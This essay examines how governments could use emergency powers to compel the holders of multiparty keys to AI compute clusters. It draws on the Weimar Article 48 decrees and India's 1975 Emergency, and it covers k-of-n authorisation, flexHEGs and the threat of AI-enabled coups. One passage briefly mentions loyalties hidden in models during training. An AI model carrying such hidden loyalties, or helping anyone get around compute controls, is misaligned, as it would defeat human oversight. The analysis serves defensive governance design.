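# Emergency powers as a way to compel the keyholders of AI compute

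## What compute keyholders are and what emergency powers can demand of them

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government gains, or that expand, when an official or public body finds that an emergency exists. Most states have them. Governments have used them to respond to invasions, epidemics and floods, and some have also used them to jail opponents and rule without a legislature. These powers are relevant to proposals for controlling large AI computing clusters, the banks of linked, specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Several researchers have suggested dividing control of the largest clusters among multiple parties, so that no single person or office could use one alone. Under such a scheme, a compute keyholder is a person or body whose approval is technically necessary before a cluster can run for a given purpose.

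A government that wanted a compute cluster to itself could send the keyholders an unlock order instead of breaking in. An unlock order is a command to approve a use of the compute or to hand over their keys. If the government based the order on emergency powers, it would appear lawful to the keyholders.

### Why a large cluster matters politically

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Unlike data and algorithms, chips can't be easily copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through compute on that difference. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of chips from its size and power consumption, its owner can deny people access to it, and regulators can measure its capacity. A handful of firms also dominate key steps in making the chips. These properties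 would be as useful to a government that wanted to take over a cluster as to one that wanted to regulate it.

Rulers who wanted to escape elections or courts have always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold the streets and clerks to process the arrests, and some of those people refuse, leak or stall. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do enough of this work to make human cooperation unnecessary. They worried about AI workforces that answer to a single leader, loyalties hidden in a model during training, and a small group with exclusive access to systems that excel at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Their argument is about where the technology leads, and no one has yet taken over a state in this way. But if they are even roughly right, compute limits the size of the AI workforce, since every running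 copy of a model needs chips. A government that could dictate what a cluster runs would then control how many of these workers there are and whom they work for.

A power grab is an attempt by officeholders to gain or keep power by escaping elections, courts or the legislature. Dividing control of clusters among keyholders is one way to make a power grab harder. But Sastry and colleagues point out that developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of performance. A government that failed to unlock the largest cluster might use a smaller one and an older model instead, so keyholders can guard only the most capable systems.

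### How k-of-n authorisation would work

In k-of-n authorisation, at least k of n keyholders must approve a job before the cluster runs it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the keyholders might be the company that runs the cluster, the national AI regulator, an auditing firm, a university and an international agency. If a ministry wants to run a model over the country's telephone records, its engineers package the job and compute a short digital fingerprint of it, which would change if anyone altered the code. They send the fingerprint and a description of the job to the five keyholders, and each keyholder who agrees signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The cluster stores the five matching public keys, which let it check signatures but not produce them. It starts the job only if it receives valid signatures from at least three keyholders.

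A government that wants this job to run needs power over three of the five keyholders. Three refusals are also enough to stop it, because only two keyholders are then left to sign. In general, if a cluster needs approval from k of its n keyholders, n − k + 1 refusals block it. Raising k without adding keyholders therefore makes the cluster harder to commandeer but lets fewer holdouts freeze it.

| Rule with five keyholders | Approvals that unlock | Refusals that block |
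|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

The location of the keyholders matters as much as their number. If four of the five live and work in one country, that country's government can compel enough of them to satisfy a 3-of-5 rule. If instead two are in one country, two in another and one in a third, no single government has legal power over three. But a government under real attack then could not use a cluster on its own soil without foreign consent, and probably few governments would agree to that.

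### What exists and what is only a proposal

Multisignature protocols, which require several parties to sign before an action can proceed, are established cryptography, and many cloud companies already run software that enforces rules on a data centre. But Sastry and colleagues describe the whole arrangement, "multiparty control" of large training runs, as speculative, and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios could justify it. In their version, the chips would begin work only after every party had signed, which is the 5-of-5 row of the table.

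The proposed precedent for compute keyholders is nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are security systems that require more than one authorised person to unlock a weapon. They show that engineers can build such a lock and that a military will accept it. They are weaker evidence that keyholders could resist a government, because the people who unlock an American weapon belong to one chain of command under the president. The lock was designed to protect against error, theft and rogue officers, not to stop the president.

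The most detailed work on building locks of this kind into AI chips concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These would pair each chip with a small "guarantee processor", inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that can prove what the chip has done and refuse to run forbidden work. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie still called flexHEGs a proposed technology in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Companies were already using and developing security modules with some of the same features, mostly for commercial purposes. But Aarne and Petrie expected many of those designs to be too weak for high-stakes use between states that distrust one another, because chip firms rush products to market and their customers are poorly placed to judge security.

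Aarne and Petrie's plan divides control over the ruleset that every chip would enforce, rather than over single jobs as Sastry and colleagues propose. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign any change to the ruleset. Each update would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip would then lock down unless some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, signed an extension. Aarne and Petrie also consider a scheme in which a change needs "k of n votes" among member states. They say a state could block a change with n − k votes, but it would need one more. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if two votes are withheld, the other three can still approve the change.

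The design of the permissions determines what a government would need from keyholders. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that small clusters could always run, and that authorities could sign particular workloads as permanently safe, such as the use of a specific model with specific safeguards. A government would need no unlock order for such a workload, and the keyholders could not revoke the permission. If permissions lapse unless someone renews them, a keyholder can eventually stop a cluster by doing nothing, whereas inaction helps whoever already has access if permissions last until someone cancels them.

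Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring each chip to have an operating licence signed by the government of the place where it is used, which would give that government full control over whether the chip runs. They concede that the government could abuse this power over individual users. Their remedy is for chips to accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips could be shut down. This protects users against a shutdown but does not stop a government that wants to run something, because it needs only one signature.

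### The weak point

The cryptography guarantees only that at least k keys took part, so a signature given under threat of prison is mathematically identical to a willing one. The keyholders are people and companies subject to some state's law, and that state can fine them, withdraw their licences, arrest them, or make refusal a crime.

Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible holders of the control rights within a country. All three are exposed to government pressure. A government can often dismiss or overrule the head of a regulator, and an auditing firm needs the state's permission to do business. An international body usually has some legal immunity, but its staff and servers are still in a host country.

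Aarne and Petrie see the danger of abuse and propose that states write protections into national law, or even into constitutions. These protections would help a good deal in ordinary times, but emergency powers exist to override ordinary law, and in some countries they allow the government to suspend parts of the constitution. The protections may therefore fail when a keyholder needs them. Aarne and Petrie also note that a user can always decline an illegal request to verify what a chip has done, but an emergency order may be legal.

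Secrecy makes it harder for keyholders to judge a government's demand. Sastry and colleagues observe that people who vote on a training run must know its relevant features, some of which may be sensitive. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a claim about a run without revealing the rest of it. Such a proof could establish how large a job is or which model it uses, but it could hardly establish that the minister who wants the job has honest reasons. In an emergency, the government is likely to classify both the job and the reasons for it.

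### Five things an order could demand

A government with legal power over keyholders, or over the company that runs the cluster, could ask for any of five things:

1. to unlock the compute for a particular job, or to hand over the keys;
2. to give the state's work priority over everyone else's;
3. to drop limits on how the state may use the compute;
4. to replace the keyholders;
5. to surrender the facility.

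The demand to unlock is the one that k-of-n authorisation counters most directly, because the government must compel k separate parties, any of whom may go to court or to the press. Signing for one job is very different from giving up a key. A keyholder who signs once can refuse next time, but a government that has collected three keys in a 3-of-5 scheme never has to ask again, and it can also withhold those three signatures from every other user.

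A government that demands priority may not need the keyholders' cooperation. It can order the operator to move the state's jobs to the front of the queue, and if the keyholders have already approved that type of job, they don't need to sign again. Other users, who might include a hospital or an opposition newspaper, then have to wait. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders first in this way without declaring an emergency.

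Limits on use are the conditions attached to an approval. Keyholders might have allowed a model to run for the interior ministry only if it refuses to identify protesters, or only if an auditor sees the logs. An order to drop such a condition could have as great an effect as an unlock order, even though the ministry already has the compute. In the flexHEG design, dropping the condition would often mean changing the ruleset, and every approver would have to sign the change.

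A government can replace the keyholders without changing the rule. If the keyholder is a public office, the government dismisses the occupant and appoints a friend, who takes over the key without any change to the hardware. Replacing a private body that controls its own key is harder. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in each device during assembly, so a law naming a new keyholder does not by itself make the chips accept that keyholder's signature. Replacement is probably the most dangerous of the five demands for a scheme whose keys belong to offices that the government fills, because it needs no cooperation from the people who would object.

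Surrendering the facility gives the state the building and the machines. If only software enforces the k-of-n rule, the scheme fails, because whoever administers the machines can rewrite the software. If the chips enforce it, soldiers in the server hall still lack the signatures. It is uncertain how long that protection would hold. Aarne and Petrie doubt that tamper protection can resist attack without outside inspections, and a government that controls the building also controls who inspects it.

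### Emergency powers and their neighbours

A declaration is a formal statement that an emergency exists, which activates emergency powers. When a United States president declares a national emergency, dozens of statutory powers become available. A decree is a rule with the force of law that the executive issues without a legislative vote. Presidents of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, issued decrees under Article 48 of its constitution. A legislature can also hand its lawmaking power to the executive by statute, as Hungary's did in 2020.

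Scholars use "state of exception" for a period in which a government lawfully sets aside part of the normal constitutional order, as India's did from 1975 to 1977. In *Constitutions of Exception*, Katz and McCubbins study the clauses that set out when and how a constitution can be legally suspended. They report that these suspensions often interrupt scheduled elections for the legislature or the chief executive, and typically bring soldiers into civilian government and reduce civil liberties. They argue that the clauses threaten democratic stability, but acknowledge that other scholars disagree.

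Martial law, ordinary delegated legislation and coups are easy to confuse with emergency powers. Under martial law, military authorities take over policing, courts or administration from civilians. A state of exception may include martial law, but many emergencies leave civilians in charge. Ordinary delegated legislation resembles rule by decree because a minister makes binding rules without a new vote. But the minister can do so at any time, within limits set by the legislature, and does not have to find that anything unusual has happened. A food safety regulation is a typical example. A coup is a seizure of power by illegal means. Its leaders often declare an emergency afterwards, but a president who holds office lawfully can use emergency powers to reach the same end without breaking the law at any single step. Keyholders would find it harder to justify refusing that president than refusing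 a colonel whose order is illegal.

### Restoring the constitution or replacing it

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, drew the best-known distinction between two uses of exceptional power. Schmitt (1926) recounts in *Dictatorship* that the state of emergency developed during the nineteenth century into a legal institution that people often called a dictatorship. It let a military commander or commissioner issue decrees, lifted protections for personal freedom, the home, the press and association, made punishments for certain crimes harsher, and allowed special courts to sit. People also used "dictatorship" to mean power that no law regulated.

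Schmitt distinguished commissarial from sovereign dictatorship. A commissarial dictator is commissioned by the existing order. The classic examples are the dictators of the Roman Republic, whom a magistrate appointed to deal with a particular danger and whose office ended within six months. Such a dictator may set laws aside to restore the conditions in which they can apply again, but may not change the constitution. A sovereign dictator uses his power to replace the existing constitution, and claims to act for the people, whom he regards as the source of all constitutions.

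Applied to compute, the distinction separates an order to run a cluster for sixty days to counter an attack on the power grid from an order that helps a government make itself irremovable. Both orders could use the same words, because a sovereign dictator has every reason to write like a commissarial one, with an end date and a reference to public safety. Keyholders have to decide whether to comply before his later conduct, such as a cancelled election or a fourth extension, exposes him.

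Schmitt had little faith in legal limits on emergencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that modern liberal constitutions acknowledge no bearer of sovereign authority, and that Schmitt argued against attempts to do without the idea of sovereignty. He defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. This definition doesn't fit every legal system, because some constitutions let a legislature end an emergency or a court strike it down. But it does suggest that a keyholder should find out early who decided that there was an emergency and whether anyone can overrule them.

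### Powers in the constitution and powers in statutes

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), sorted emergency powers by where they come from. In the constitutional model, the constitution provides for emergencies. Declaring one switches the state from its normal rules to exceptional ones, which may permit things that no ordinary statute could. Weimar Germany and India followed this model. In the legislative model, the constitution stays fully in force and the legislature passes statutes that give the executive special powers. The United States mostly works this way. Hungary has combined the two. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had in recent decades mostly relied on statutes, even where their constitutions offered stronger powers.

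A keyholder would challenge an order differently under each model. An order under the constitutional model may lawfully override the rights that a keyholder would cite in refusing, so the keyholder could mainly challenge procedure, by asking whether the right body made the declaration and whether it is still in force. An order under a statute can go no further than the statute allows, and a lawyer can check this quickly by comparing the two texts. The legislative model is therefore probably safer in a single case, but it becomes riskier over time because an emergency statute stays on the books after the crisis that produced it, and later governments can use it for purposes that its drafters never considered. Legislatures wrote most of the emergency statutes now in force before anyone had thought of keyholders, so courts would have to settle under pressure how old language about "property"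 or "facilities" applies to a cryptographic signature.

A keyholder who receives an unlock order can read its legal basis on the first page, but its purpose is much harder to see. Whether an emergency basis is by itself a reason to distrust the order depends on which governments use emergency powers and what other laws they could use instead. If governments planning a power grab use emergency powers far more often than honest governments do, the basis is evidence about the purpose, and keyholder rules could reasonably put such an order to a stricter test than other lawful orders. If honest governments use the same powers nearly as often, or if a dishonest one can get the same compute under an everyday statute, a stricter test would mostly slow down people dealing with a real emergency.

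## Decrees with the force of law: Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution

Between 1919 and 1933, German governments used Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution, an emergency power, to put down revolts, enact a financial bill that parliament had rejected, depose the government of the largest state and finally jail the opposition. Because they cited the same legal basis for such different ends, the Weimar record is a fair test of how much a keyholder could learn about an order from its legal basis alone.

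### What the article allowed

Voters elected the president for seven years, while the chancellor, who ran the government, needed the confidence of the Reichstag, the national parliament. German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)* gives the main paragraphs of Article 48 in English. Under the first, if a state failed in its duties to the Reich (the national state), the president could enforce them with the army, a step known as a Reich execution. The second paragraph gave the president the emergency power proper. If public order and security were "seriously disturbed or endangered", the president could take the measures necessary to restore them, and could temporarily suspend seven articles on basic rights.

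Those seven articles protected personal liberty, the home, private communications, free expression, assembly, association and property. While they were suspended, a company that refused an unlock order could not rely on the constitution if the police arrested its directors, searched its offices, tapped its telephones or seized its machines. The government could also close any newspaper that reported the refusal.

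The president decided for himself whether an emergency existed, without a vote or a court finding, and the text did not define which disturbances counted. Article 50 required the chancellor or a minister to countersign every decree, but this two-key rule was an independent check only while the chancellor drew his support from the Reichstag. Article 53 let the president appoint and dismiss the chancellor, so one signatory could replace the other.

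The third paragraph required the president to inform the Reichstag of his measures without delay, and the Reichstag could annul them by a simple majority. The Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, had no part in this. A decree took effect at once and needed no later vote of approval. The article set no date on which it would lapse, so a decree stayed in force whenever the Reichstag was not sitting or was too divided to form a majority against it.

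Article 48 did not expressly allow the president to make law. Governments inferred that power, in part from the Reichstag's right to annul his measures. The article also left its details to a later statute, which the Reichstag never passed. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, an entry in the Reichstag's register, lists a motion to enact it by a deputy named Leicht and his colleagues as late as 1932. Without that statute, the limits of Article 48 in practice depended mostly on what earlier governments had done without being stopped.

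### How dissolution disabled the check

Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same cause, and required an election within sixty days. If the Reichstag repealed one of his decrees, he could dissolve it in response.

In the summer of 1930, with the Depression under way, the Reichstag voted down a financial reform bill proposed by Chancellor Heinrich Brüning. Brüning made no serious attempt to negotiate and instead asked President Paul von Hindenburg to issue the bill as an emergency decree. No German government had previously decreed a bill that the Reichstag had rejected, and critics questioned whether the constitution permitted it. On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221, as Article 48 entitled it to do, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day.

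The annulment was valid, but there was no Reichstag to annul the next decree, which Hindenburg issued on 26 July to relieve "financial, economic and social" distress. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen* lists three later motions to repeal it, one each from Communist, Nazi and German National deputies. These motions had to wait for the new Reichstag, elected on 14 September, fifty-eight days after the dissolution. The limit on dissolutions, "only once for the same cause", gave little protection because a new dispute could always count as a new cause.

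In the September election the Nazis won 107 seats and the Communists 77, and Brüning lost any prospect of a stable majority. The Reichstag then stopped passing his important bills, but it voted down the motions of no confidence in him and the motions to repeal his decrees (Messer 1988, *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten betreffend die Wiederherstellung der öffentlichen Sicherheit und Ordnung*). The moderate parties probably remembered July 1930 and feared that another successful repeal could bring another dissolution and still more Nazi deputies.

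| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Statutes it passed | Decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

By 1932 the German president was issuing twelve decrees for every statute, although the wording of the Reichstag's right to repeal them had not changed. The drafters of France's 1958 constitution, who knew this history, barred the president from dissolving the National Assembly while using emergency powers.

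### Ebert's decrees in the crisis of 1923

A government can issue many decrees without wanting to escape parliament. Morsey's *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1992) counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts, which are statutes that let the executive make law by decree, for the years 1919 to 1923. The president then was Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat who defended the republic. Hindenburg issued fewer emergency decrees, 109, but did so in three years, from 1930 to 1932.

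The republic was in real danger in 1923. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and hyperinflation was destroying the currency. Ebert gave Chancellor Wilhelm Cuno wide latitude under Article 48 to deal with inflation. This was controversial even then, because it was unclear whether an article about public order covered economic policy.

In October the Communist Party joined the Social Democratic governments of Saxony and Thuringia, secretly hoping to start a revolution from inside them. Ebert ordered a Reich execution and sent troops into both states to force the Communists out of office. This was a drastic step against governments that had come to power democratically, but Ebert used the article in agreement with the cabinet and the Reichstag, the national parliament. The Reichstag continued to exist and could have annulled his decrees.

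Among his successors, Brüning also used Article 48 for economic policy, and Franz von Papen, who succeeded Brüning at the start of June 1932, could cite Saxony as a precedent when he deposed a state government himself.

### The takeover of Prussia, July 1932

Prussia contained about two thirds of Germany's land and people. Its police force of 90,000 was almost as large as the national army of 100,000. A coalition under the Social Democrat Otto Braun governed the state. In the election of April 1932 the Nazis and Communists won 219 of the 423 seats in its parliament. They would not govern together, and no majority was possible without one of them, so Braun stayed on as caretaker.

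Papen had no majority in the Reichstag and governed with Hindenburg's backing. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 4 June, before it could bring Papen down. On 14 June Papen's government lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, and street fighting grew worse. The Reich government later told the court that 461 clashes between 1 June and 20 July had killed 82 people. Those figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but the danger was real, and even the Social Democrats' newspaper wrote of a permanent civil war.

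Papen's cabinet decided to take over Prussia before the violence that gave Papen his public justification. According to Messer, the cabinet made the decision on 11 July, and on 12 July it set the takeover for ten in the morning on 20 July. On 14 July Hindenburg signed the decrees without a date and left Papen to decide when to use them. The violence, a gun battle during an SA march through the town of Altona, happened on 17 July.

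The main decree, which had no end date, made Papen Reich commissioner for Prussia. It let him dismiss the Prussian ministers, take over the prime minister's duties and appoint others to run the ministries. A second decree, for Berlin and the surrounding province of Brandenburg, suspended all seven rights and put the police under the defence minister. Anyone there who disobeyed his orders on public safety faced prison or a fine of up to 15,000 marks.

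Carl Severing, Prussia's interior minister, told Papen that he would yield only to force. That afternoon a newly appointed police chief and two officers came to his office, and he left. Soldiers arrested the head of the Berlin police and released him after he gave up his post in writing. The commissioners then replaced senior officials across Prussia, and the administration kept working throughout. If the interior ministry had held the key to a compute cluster, Papen's appointee would have controlled that key by evening.

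The Reichstag could not act on the day of the decree because it had already been dissolved. A committee that guarded parliament's rights between elections voted for repeal, but Papen's government refused to recognise the vote. After the election of 31 July, Rudolf Breitscheid and other Social Democrats moved to repeal the decree, as the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Preußen* records. The new Reichstag, however, had no workable majority.

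Prussia also sued in the State Court at Leipzig, which heard constitutional disputes between the states and the Reich. Bavaria and Baden joined the case. On 25 July the court declined to suspend the decree while it considered the case, and it ruled on 25 October, 97 days after the takeover. The Kemberger Zeitung, a local newspaper, printed the decision and a summary of the reasons in *Der Leipziger Spruch* (1932).

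The judges accepted the second paragraph of Article 48 as a basis for the decree but rejected the first, because Prussia had not breached its duties to the Reich. They held that public order was obviously in serious danger and that the president could reasonably conclude that all the power of the Reich and Prussia should be placed under one authority. Prussia argued that the Reich government had helped cause the disorder. The judges replied that this made no difference. Papen could therefore take over the ministers' powers temporarily, but he could not permanently remove the ministers or represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the Reichstag or the state's own parliament.

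Both sides claimed victory. In London, The Spectator (1932) took the ruling as proof that Article 48 had limits and as a blow to the government's prestige. *October 1932*, a chronology of the republic, says the ruling validated the takeover in practice, since the commissioners carried on as before. Events support the chronology. Although Braun's ministers kept their salaries and their right to speak for Prussia, Papen's commissioners still controlled the police. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his lieutenant Hermann Göring took over the commissioner's post at the Prussian interior ministry, which gave him control of the police.

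### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

On 27 February 1933, six days before a national election, fire damaged the Reichstag building. Hitler's government claimed that a Communist revolution had begun. The next day Hindenburg signed the Decree for the Protection of People and State, usually called the Reichstag Fire Decree, under Article 48. It suspended the same seven rights as Papen's Berlin decree, but across the whole country. The government could now detain people without the usual legal safeguards, ban newspapers and meetings, open letters, search homes and confiscate property. The Nazis, who controlled the police in Prussia, used these powers first against the Communists.

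Article 48 allowed the president to suspend rights "temporarily". Morsey writes that the Fire Decree created a permanent state of emergency and remained the real constitution of the Third Reich. Thousands of Hitler's later decrees cited it.

The Enabling Act of March 1933 was legally a statute, not an Article 48 decree. The Reichstag passed it on 23 March under Article 76, the rule for amending the constitution, and it gave the cabinet the power to make law. Popular accounts often conflate the Act with Article 48 decrees. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* describes Hitler as relying on the constitutional article's precedent to pass the Act.

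Article 76 required two thirds of the members to be present and two thirds of those present to agree, so arresting opponents reduced the number of votes needed. In a chamber of 600 with everyone present, an amendment needs 400 votes. If the police have locked up 100 opponents, it needs only 334. The Nazis had spent more than three weeks before the vote arresting and intimidating the opposition under the Fire Decree, so the majority was hardly free. Still, Morsey observes that the Nazi leaders won the vote more easily than they had expected. Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda chief, wrote in his diary the next day that they were now masters of the Reich under the constitution as well.

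An unlock order based on the Enabling Act would have cited a law that two thirds of an elected parliament had approved, so a keyholder watching for emergency decrees might have found nothing to object to.

### Did Article 48 bring down the republic?

Historians disagree about whether Article 48 caused Weimar's collapse or served the people who brought it about. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum takes the first view and suggests that no contradiction in the Weimar system had more far-reaching effects. Messer argues that because the president could keep a government going without a majority, the parties in the Reichstag could refuse to compromise and leave him to deal with the consequences. In Messer's judgement, governing this way was bound to ruin the parliamentary system in the long run.

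Ernst Rudolf Huber, the constitutional historian on whom Messer relies most, puts the most weight on the breakdown of parliament. In his account, the Reichstag of the early 1930s could form a majority only to reject things, and somebody had to govern. He even treats the takeover of Prussia as the state defending itself against civil war and against a Nazi government in Prussia that would have commanded the Prussian police. His account deserves some caution, since he had been a pupil of Carl Schmitt, who defended the takeover in court, and himself became a prominent jurist of the Nazi state. Even if Papen meant to keep the Prussian police from the Nazis, his decree created the post through which Göring took control of them about six months later.

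The republic might have fallen even without Article 48, since Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor through his ordinary power of appointment and the Enabling Act went through the ordinary amendment procedure. It is harder to argue that the takeover of Prussia would have happened anyway. The State Court found no breach of duty that could have justified it under the article's first paragraph, and without the second paragraph Papen would have had to break the law openly in front of 90,000 armed police.

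They might not have fought even then. The Social Democratic leadership had decided on 16 July not to resist by force, because it feared a civil war. But it also held back because it could still go to court, and that reason depended on Papen having a plausible legal case. Article 48 probably made it easier for officials to obey the republic's enemies, though it did not create those enemies.

### What a keyholder could have known that day

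Suppose an unlock order had arrived with each of these decrees. In October 1923, a keyholder in Saxony would have seen the president send troops against a democratic state government because of a secret Communist plan. That would have looked alarming, but the reassuring facts were in Berlin, where the Reichstag still existed and the president was acting with its agreement.

In July 1932 the order would have cited the same article and been directed at the same kind of target. The keyholder could not have known that Hindenburg had signed it undated, or that the cabinet had chosen its date before the shooting in Altona. The violence was real, so checking whether there was an emergency would not have helped. But the decree itself showed that it gave control of Prussia to the chancellor who had asked for it. It had no end date, and any newspaper reader knew that the Reichstag was dissolved and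 that an election was eleven days away. A keyholder who waited for the State Court to rule would have waited until late October, and in Berlin would have risked prison in the meantime.

On 28 February 1933, people outside the government could not have established overnight whether a Communist rising had begun. They could see, however, that the decree let a government facing an election in five days close its opponents' newspapers and ban their meetings. Again, there was no Reichstag to annul the decree.

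The lack of a working parliament was thus easier to verify than the government's account of the danger, and it was the better warning in 1932 and 1933. It would also have raised suspicion about Brüning's decree of 26 July 1930, which dealt with public finances and unemployment during a depression.

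## Proclamations that suspend rights: India's Emergency of 1975 to 1977

On 25 June 1975 India's president, on the advice of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, proclaimed an emergency that lasted 21 months. Her government jailed opposition leaders and censored the press. Parliament kept meeting, so the best warning available to an outsider in Weimar Germany, that no parliament was sitting to annul a decree, would have failed in India. Parliament approved the proclamation and amended the constitution to protect it, and in 1976 the Supreme Court held that people detained without trial could not ask a judge to release them.

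### What articles 352 and 359 allowed

India's president is head of state but acts on the advice of the council of ministers, which the prime minister leads. In 1975, article 352 of the constitution let the president proclaim an emergency if he was satisfied that war, external aggression or "internal disturbance" threatened the security of India or any part of it. The constitution didn't define internal disturbance, so a government could apply it to strikes and marches. A proclamation took effect at once and lapsed after two months unless both houses of parliament approved it by simple majority. Once approved, it had no end date.

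Under article 358, any proclamation automatically freed the government from article 19, which protects speech, assembly and movement. Article 359 required a separate order, in which the president named other fundamental rights. Those rights stayed in the constitution, but nobody could enforce them in court. Weimar's article 48 let the president suspend only seven rights, while article 359, as it stood in 1975, let the president block enforcement of any fundamental right.

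When the crisis of June 1975 began, India was still under an emergency that the president had proclaimed in December 1971, during a war with Pakistan. The Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA), which let officials detain people without trial, also dated from 1971. In November 1974 the president used article 359 to stop one class of MISA detainees from going to court. The Supreme Court of India's *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur vs. S. S. Shukla Etc. Etc* (1976) sets out these earlier steps. Before the proclamation of 25 June, therefore, Gandhi's government could already detain people without trial and had not been bound by article 19 for more than three years.

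### From the Allahabad judgment to the cabinet meeting

On 12 June 1975 Jagmohanlal Sinha, a judge of the Allahabad High Court, found that Gandhi had misused government machinery in her 1971 election campaign and barred her from elected office for six years. Raj Narain, the socialist she had beaten in her constituency, had brought the case. According to the Press Information Bureau's *The Emergency in India* (2025), a government factsheet for the fiftieth anniversary, Jayaprakash Narayan was then leading a protest movement in Bihar and Gujarat, driven by inflation, unemployment and a belief that the government was corrupt.

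Gandhi appealed. On 24 June a Supreme Court judge let her remain prime minister until the court decided the case, but barred her from voting in parliament, according to Open's *14 Days to the Darkest Phase of Indian Democracy*. The next evening Narayan and other opposition leaders, who wanted her to resign, addressed a huge rally in Delhi.

The arrests were already in preparation. According to Republic World (2023), Delhi's lieutenant governor, Krishan Chand, later testified that Gandhi had made the decision at a meeting at her house early that evening. A book extract in Scroll reports that he also confirmed she had seen and approved every name on the arrest list.

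The most detailed evidence about that night comes from the Shah Commission, an inquiry that the next government set up under former chief justice J. C. Shah. The journalist Inder Jit (1978) described its first report shortly before parliament received it. Gandhi's additional private secretary took the proclamation to President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, who signed it at about 11.30 p.m. The president's own secretary had told him to sign only if the council of ministers advised it, and the council had not met. Gandhi said there was no time to call the cabinet and relied on Rule 12 of the government's rules of business, which let the prime minister permit departures from the other rules.

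But the cabinet could meet at one hour's notice, and the rules required emergency proclamations to go to it. Officials woke the cabinet secretary at about 4.30 a.m., and the ministers met at six, about six and a half hours after the signature, and approved the proclamation. By then the police had spent the night arresting politicians, including Narayan and the former deputy prime minister Morarji Desai, so any minister who objected would have been objecting to a power already in use.

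Police arrested several leaders before the government issued its formal instructions on arrests on 26 June. In the Lok Sabha's *Oral Answers* (1977), a minister admitted that no record existed of orders given orally or by telephone. On 27 June the president used article 359 to stop anyone from going to court to enforce the rights to equality before the law and to life and personal liberty, or the protections for detainees. Within four days of the proclamation, a change to MISA also removed the duty to tell these detainees why the state was holding them.

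### Switching off the newspapers

Most of Delhi's national newspapers had their offices and presses on one street, Bahadur Shah Zafar Marg. On the night of the arrests, a telephone call to the Delhi Municipal Corporation was enough to cut off the street's electricity, according to The Leaflet's *Predicament of the press during the Emergency*. The power had been failing all that day, so nobody at the Indian Express had reason to suspect censorship. In Outlook's *Dark Chapter & Worse*, one of the newspaper's reporters remembers asking the electricity utility to fix the supply before the presses rolled, and a manager assuring him that staff were working on it.

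The power cut was crude, silencing the National Herald, a daily that supported Gandhi's Congress party, but missing the Hindustan Times and the Statesman, which had their offices in Connaught Place. Police seized copies of those two papers, which lost power the following day, according to Common Cause's *Muzzling of the Indian Press*. In *The Emergency*, Krishnan, who worked at the National Herald, remembers two days without electricity. According to a summary of the Shah Commission's findings in ThePrint, the cut lasted three days and was meant to gain time until the censors were ready.

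Cutting power to the newspapers required only a utility whose staff followed orders, perhaps without knowing the reason, whereas censorship needs officials to read every page and editors to submit to them. A government could also cut power to a data centre. This would deny the cluster to its other users whatever the keyholders said, but it could not make the cluster run a job without their signatures. A power cut that silences the press is probably a larger danger to keyholders, though an indirect one, because k-of-n authorisation protects them partly by letting any keyholder under pressure go to the press. On 26 June 1975, most of the capital's newspapers could not print the news that the opposition was in jail.

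### How many people the government detained

The Shah Commission counted nearly 35,000 people detained without trial under MISA. A larger figure in circulation, about 111,000, also includes people arrested under the Defence and Internal Security of India Rules, emergency regulations that created offences but did not provide for detention without trial.

Within weeks of the Emergency's end, the new home minister told parliament that officials had detained 34,630 people under MISA between 25 June 1975 and 19 March 1977 (Lok Sabha, *Written Answers*, 1977). They held 28,386 of them, or 82 per cent, under section 16A, which the government had added for the Emergency, and the other 6,244 under the act's ordinary provisions, which did not require an emergency. Section 16A lapsed when the Emergency ended on 21 March, and everyone held under it went free. Four days later, 6,851 people were still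 in detention under the ordinary provisions (Rajya Sabha, *Statement by Minister re. Detention during Emergency*, 1977).

A test that looked only for emergency powers would have caught about four fifths of the MISA detentions. Section 16A appealed to the government because it required fewer reasons and less review. A government that wanted compute quickly would have a similar motive to choose an emergency power over an ordinary statute.

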